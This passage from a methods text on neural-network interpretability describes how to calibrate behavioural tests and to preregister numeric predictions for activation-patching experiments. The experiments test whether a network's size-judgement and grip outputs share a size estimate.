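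The counts in the last column already reflect any relation between the two measures. Multiplying the two measures' separate likelihood ratios together would be wrong if, for example, networks with a strong dissociation also tended to have weakly linked errors.

The calibration can fail if the researcher is wrong about which reference networks have separate pathways. For example, training may have divided a shared trunk's units between the outputs, as it did for faces and objects. The narrow final stage makes this harder, but it could still happen in earlier layers, so the researcher should check some reference networks by intervention.

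Good results on known systems also show only how a test performs in the best case. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends testing an analysis on simulated data with known parameters, but cautions that the process behind real behaviour is probably more complex than any model. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* says that researchers usually do such checks before collecting data, as they do with power calculations, and that a more complicated process can always generate the same data as a simple one. For instance, the noise test could not detect the earlier split of a shared network into two identical copies.

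### Predicting the effect of an intervention

The behavioural results favour a shared trunk, but they do not show which components the outputs share or at which layer. Before looking inside the network, the researcher writes down which intervention should change which output, and by how much.

Activation patching allows exact predictions because the researcher has already measured the response slopes. In the patching test described earlier, the copied activity comes from a plain target 3 pixels wider. If this activity carries all the size information that an output uses, that output should change by its slope times 3 pixels, which is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 pixels for the size judgement and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 pixels for the grip.

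| Activity copied at layer 4 | Expected change if the pathways are separate | Expected change if the outputs share one size estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace found for the size judgement | Judgement +2.4, grip 0 | Judgement +2.4, grip +2.7 |
| Subspace found for the grip | Judgement 0, grip +2.7 | Judgement +2.4, grip +2.7 |
| Whole layer | Judgement +2.4, grip +2.7 | Judgement +2.4, grip +2.7 |

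The last row checks that the patching works. The first two distinguish the structures, and plain discs make their results easier to interpret because only the target's size changes. Similarly, Jonas and Kording think removing transistors from the chip would have been more informative if they could have made it repeat a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game.

The researcher must also decide in advance what counts as a match. They might require an intended change of at least 80% of the predicted value, which is 1.9 pixels for the judgement and 2.2 for the grip. For an output that should not change, they could require an equivalence test to show a change of less than 0.3 pixels in either direction.

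The researcher should also state the earlier prediction numerically. Removing a component that adjusts the size judgement for the target's surroundings should reduce the judgement's corrected illusion effect from 2.0 to less than 0.5 and change neither response slope by more than 10%.

The relevant units may differ between copies, so the researcher should specify the procedure for finding each subspace, develop it on 40 of the 80 copies, and apply it unchanged to the other 40.

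The results may match neither column. If copying the judgement's subspace raises the judgement by 2.3 pixels and the grip by 1.2, the grip has changed by 44% of the amount expected from a shared estimate. The outputs may share some size information at layer 4 and diverge more fully in later layers. The researcher could look for the same effect at layers 5 to 8, but would need newly trained copies to test any explanation these results suggest.
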